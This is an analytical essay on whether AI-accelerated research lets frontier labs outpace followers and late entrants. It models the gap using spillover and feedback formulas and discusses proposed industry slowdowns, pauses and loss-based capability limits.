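Anthropic staff who use the company's best internal model report much larger gains, putting their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR finds such answers hard to interpret, but they could still be consistent with a doubling of the overall pace. Suppose half the time needed for each improvement is spent waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes the other half 12 times as fast. Each improvement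 then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 times as long, so progress is only 1.85 times as fast.

OpenAI's Pachocki, however, attributes the company's steep fall in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. He thinks AI could bring many pretraining advances in quick succession as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. Capabilities have also sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on three of four measures sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no change.

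Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. That is under a fifth of Grok 4's training compute and would cost less than about $220 million at the chip rental price used earlier. The European Future AI Initiative's proposed computing hours would cover one such run a year. A late entrant might therefore be able to afford a frontier-sized training run, but it would also have to pay for the research behind the training method, and Anthropic has been speeding up that kind of research.

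### Faster for everyone, or only for the leader

Whether this acceleration puts the leaders out of reach depends on who gets it. In the table, a follower is 10 points behind a leader, and both have gained 10 points a year until now. The table compares what happens if both double their pace with what happens if only the leader does.

| Year | Gap if both speed up | Lag (months) | Gap if only the leader does | Lag (months) |
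|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 20 | 12 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 30 | 18 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 40 | 24 |

If every developer starts progressing twice as fast, a follower's lag in months halves, as Kokotajlo pointed out, but if only the leader speeds up, the lag grows every year.

The table leaves out what the follower learns from the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds this to a model of two rival countries. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and the paper is mainly about whether the United States and China could agree to pause AI development, but its account of the follower applies more widely. In simplified form, the gap G changes each month by

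r − f − dG,

where r is the leader's monthly progress, f is what the follower achieves by its own research, and d is the share of the gap that spillovers close. A follower far behind has a lot to learn from the leader, and one close behind has little. The gap therefore moves towards the level at which the terms cancel out, G = (r − f)/d.

With r = 1, f = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the gap settles at 5 points, which is five months of the leader's progress. If spillovers close only 3% of the gap a month (d = 0.03), it settles at about 17 points. The table shows some variations.

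| Follower | r | f | d | Gap settles at | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns a lot from the leader | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 5 |
| Learns little from the leader | 1 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 17 | 17 |
| Learns little, but has a better method | 1 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 5 | 5 |
| Learns a lot, and everyone's research doubles in speed | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 5 |
| Learns a lot, but only the leader's research doubles in speed | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 15 | 7.5 |

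An entrant using a different technical approach probably has the smaller d. Moonshot can train on Claude's answers, but AMI Labs can't use them to give a robot a sense of motion. To stay as close to the leader as the borrower in the first row, the entrant has to make 0.85 points of progress a month through its own research instead of 0.5.

Spillovers also can't carry a follower past the leader, because they shrink to nothing as the gap closes. A follower overtakes a leader that keeps improving only if its own research is faster than the leader's (f greater than r). Copying can therefore keep a company close behind for years, but no more than that. A company that takes a different technical approach is less sure of staying close but has a chance at a higher f.

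A general speed-up helps followers less in this model than in the earlier table. The lag drops from 5 months to 2.5, but then climbs back to 5 unless knowledge also spreads faster.

Gan's own value of d, 0.106, is based on the assumptions that the follower is six months behind and would need a year to catch a leader that stopped. Both assumptions come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured d directly, and the 0.03 is an illustration.

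### When a lead feeds on itself

The simplified formula treats r as fixed, but better AI may speed up the leader's research. One way to include this is to let each point of the gap add b to the leader's monthly progress, so that the gap changes by r − f + (b − d)G. With b = 0.05, the gap to the follower that learns a lot settles at 10 points instead of 5. For the follower that learns little, b is larger than d, so the gap never settles. If it starts at 12 points, it reaches 22 after one year and 51 after three. This feedback lengthens a copier's lag only from 5 months to about 7, but it could leave an entrant on a different route with no chance of catching up.

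This runaway result assumes that the leader's advantage in tools grows with the gap, which isn't the case if the leader sells its models. An entrant can then use those models for its research, however poor its own are, and its tools lag the leader's only by the leader's delay in releasing them. If that delay stays constant, so does the leader's advantage. For a lead to keep compounding, the leaders have to hold back their best models or run them on far more compute than rivals can afford.

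There is some evidence of both. The gains that METR found at Anthropic came from unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that suggests how much such a head start helps. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released about four months later, and asked them to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

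A leader that used each model privately for four months might have a similar advantage on similar work. If waiting for experiments still took up half of research time, the leader's overall pace would be about 1.3 times that of a rival with the older model. This rough figure comes from a single task, but an advantage of that size, repeated with every generation of models, would be a serious problem for a company already behind.

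Leaders also have a growing reason to keep their methods secret. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts to METR's report partly by saying that the details would show others how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). In Gan's terms, secrecy lowers d while AI-driven research raises r. A follower that relies on spillovers loses more from secrecy than an entrant that never received many.

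Microsoft's latest results suggest that a rich follower can still come close to the leaders. Thezvi reports that its MAI-2 base model has a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test, roughly the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies split text into tokens in the same way, so the losses are comparable. But Microsoft has been OpenAI's partner since 2019, and few late entrants have that sort of access.

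### What an entrant can do with the leaders' models

The same public models that help the leaders could also make it cheaper for an entrant to search for a new method. An entrant with ten researchers and good coding agents can try ideas that would once have needed a much larger staff. This matters particularly when the approach is new, because the entrant has to fund its own failed experiments.

Until recently, AI agents working alone were not very good at AI research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test from the summer of 2026 on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, to cut the time by each further 1%, and most of those hours went into ideas that failed. It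 then let six AI models try, with a budget of up to $10,000 each. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, cut the time by about 1% and 1.5% respectively.

Newer models would probably do better, and improvements were hard to find in the contest because so many people had already looked for them. An entrant's own training code has had much less attention. The contest's whole 33-fold speed-up equals about 350 successive gains of 1%. At $2,500 each, they would cost just under $900,000, which a SPRIND team could afford out of its first grant. This estimate is very uncertain, and a gain in a two-minute training run may disappear at full scale.

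Agents can help less with choosing a technical approach, because developers train models by reinforcement learning on tasks with quick, checkable answers, and a new research direction may take years to prove right or wrong. An entrant therefore depends on the judgment of people such as LeCun and Silver. The leaders can't yet hand this part of their own research to AI either, so their better models help them least here.

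### What a deliberate slowdown would give followers

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety work could catch up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. OpenAI had already paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer and put its largest planned training run on hold. The obvious objection is that a rival may use the time to catch up, as the headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests.

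In November, Amodei proposed more specific rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. This would weaken the feedback that lets a lead reinforce itself. If a leader normally had a new model to itself for four months and the wait began when training ended, it could use the model for private research for only one or two months.

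How much the leaders can slow down without losing their lead depends on how the followers make progress. In Gan's main scenario, a leader six months ahead could stop and remain in front for 12 months, because the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from spillovers, which fade as it approaches the stopped leader. Under the simplified formula, a stopped leader stays ahead for ln(1 + dG/f)/d months, which is about seven months against the follower that settled 5 points behind and 23 months against the one that settled 17 points behind.

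A leader that slowed down without stopping could stay ahead much longer. Gan calculates that it would keep its lead by using just under 1% of its compute to improve capabilities, compared with 50% at full speed. But this assumes that the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace when the two are equally capable. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and was six months behind, it would catch up with a stopped leader in 4.4 months instead of 12.

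The dispute over how large a lead a slowdown needs is partly about how much Chinese laboratories rely on copying. A six-month lead is comfortable if they mostly copy, as the House Homeland Security Committee believes, but thin if they would invent nearly as much on their own.

The margin also shrinks during an agreed pause, because both sides keep adding chips. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a follower that broke the agreement at the start would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier, compared with 8.6 months after a one-year pause and 5.7 months after two years. In Gan's example, the two countries are therefore willing to keep the agreement for about 19 months, or about 32 months if the cost of monitoring is halved.

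It is unclear whether the leaders will slow down. METR found Anthropic moving at twice its old pace during the same weeks that Amodei made the appeal. Anthropic also says in its share prospectus that the appeal "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as thezvi notes.

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to exceed certain limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, until they can monitor their models better. The leaders would then stop at a known level, which a late entrant could still reach even if its method needed three more years. Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining loss alone would miss gains from reinforcement learning and push developers towards it.

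A different technical approach makes the measurement even harder. A JEPA that predicts how objects move has no loss on OpenAI's code, and researchers can calculate only an upper bound on a diffusion model's loss. Unless the rules also tested what finished systems can do, an entrant with an unusual design could exceed the agreed limit without anyone noticing.
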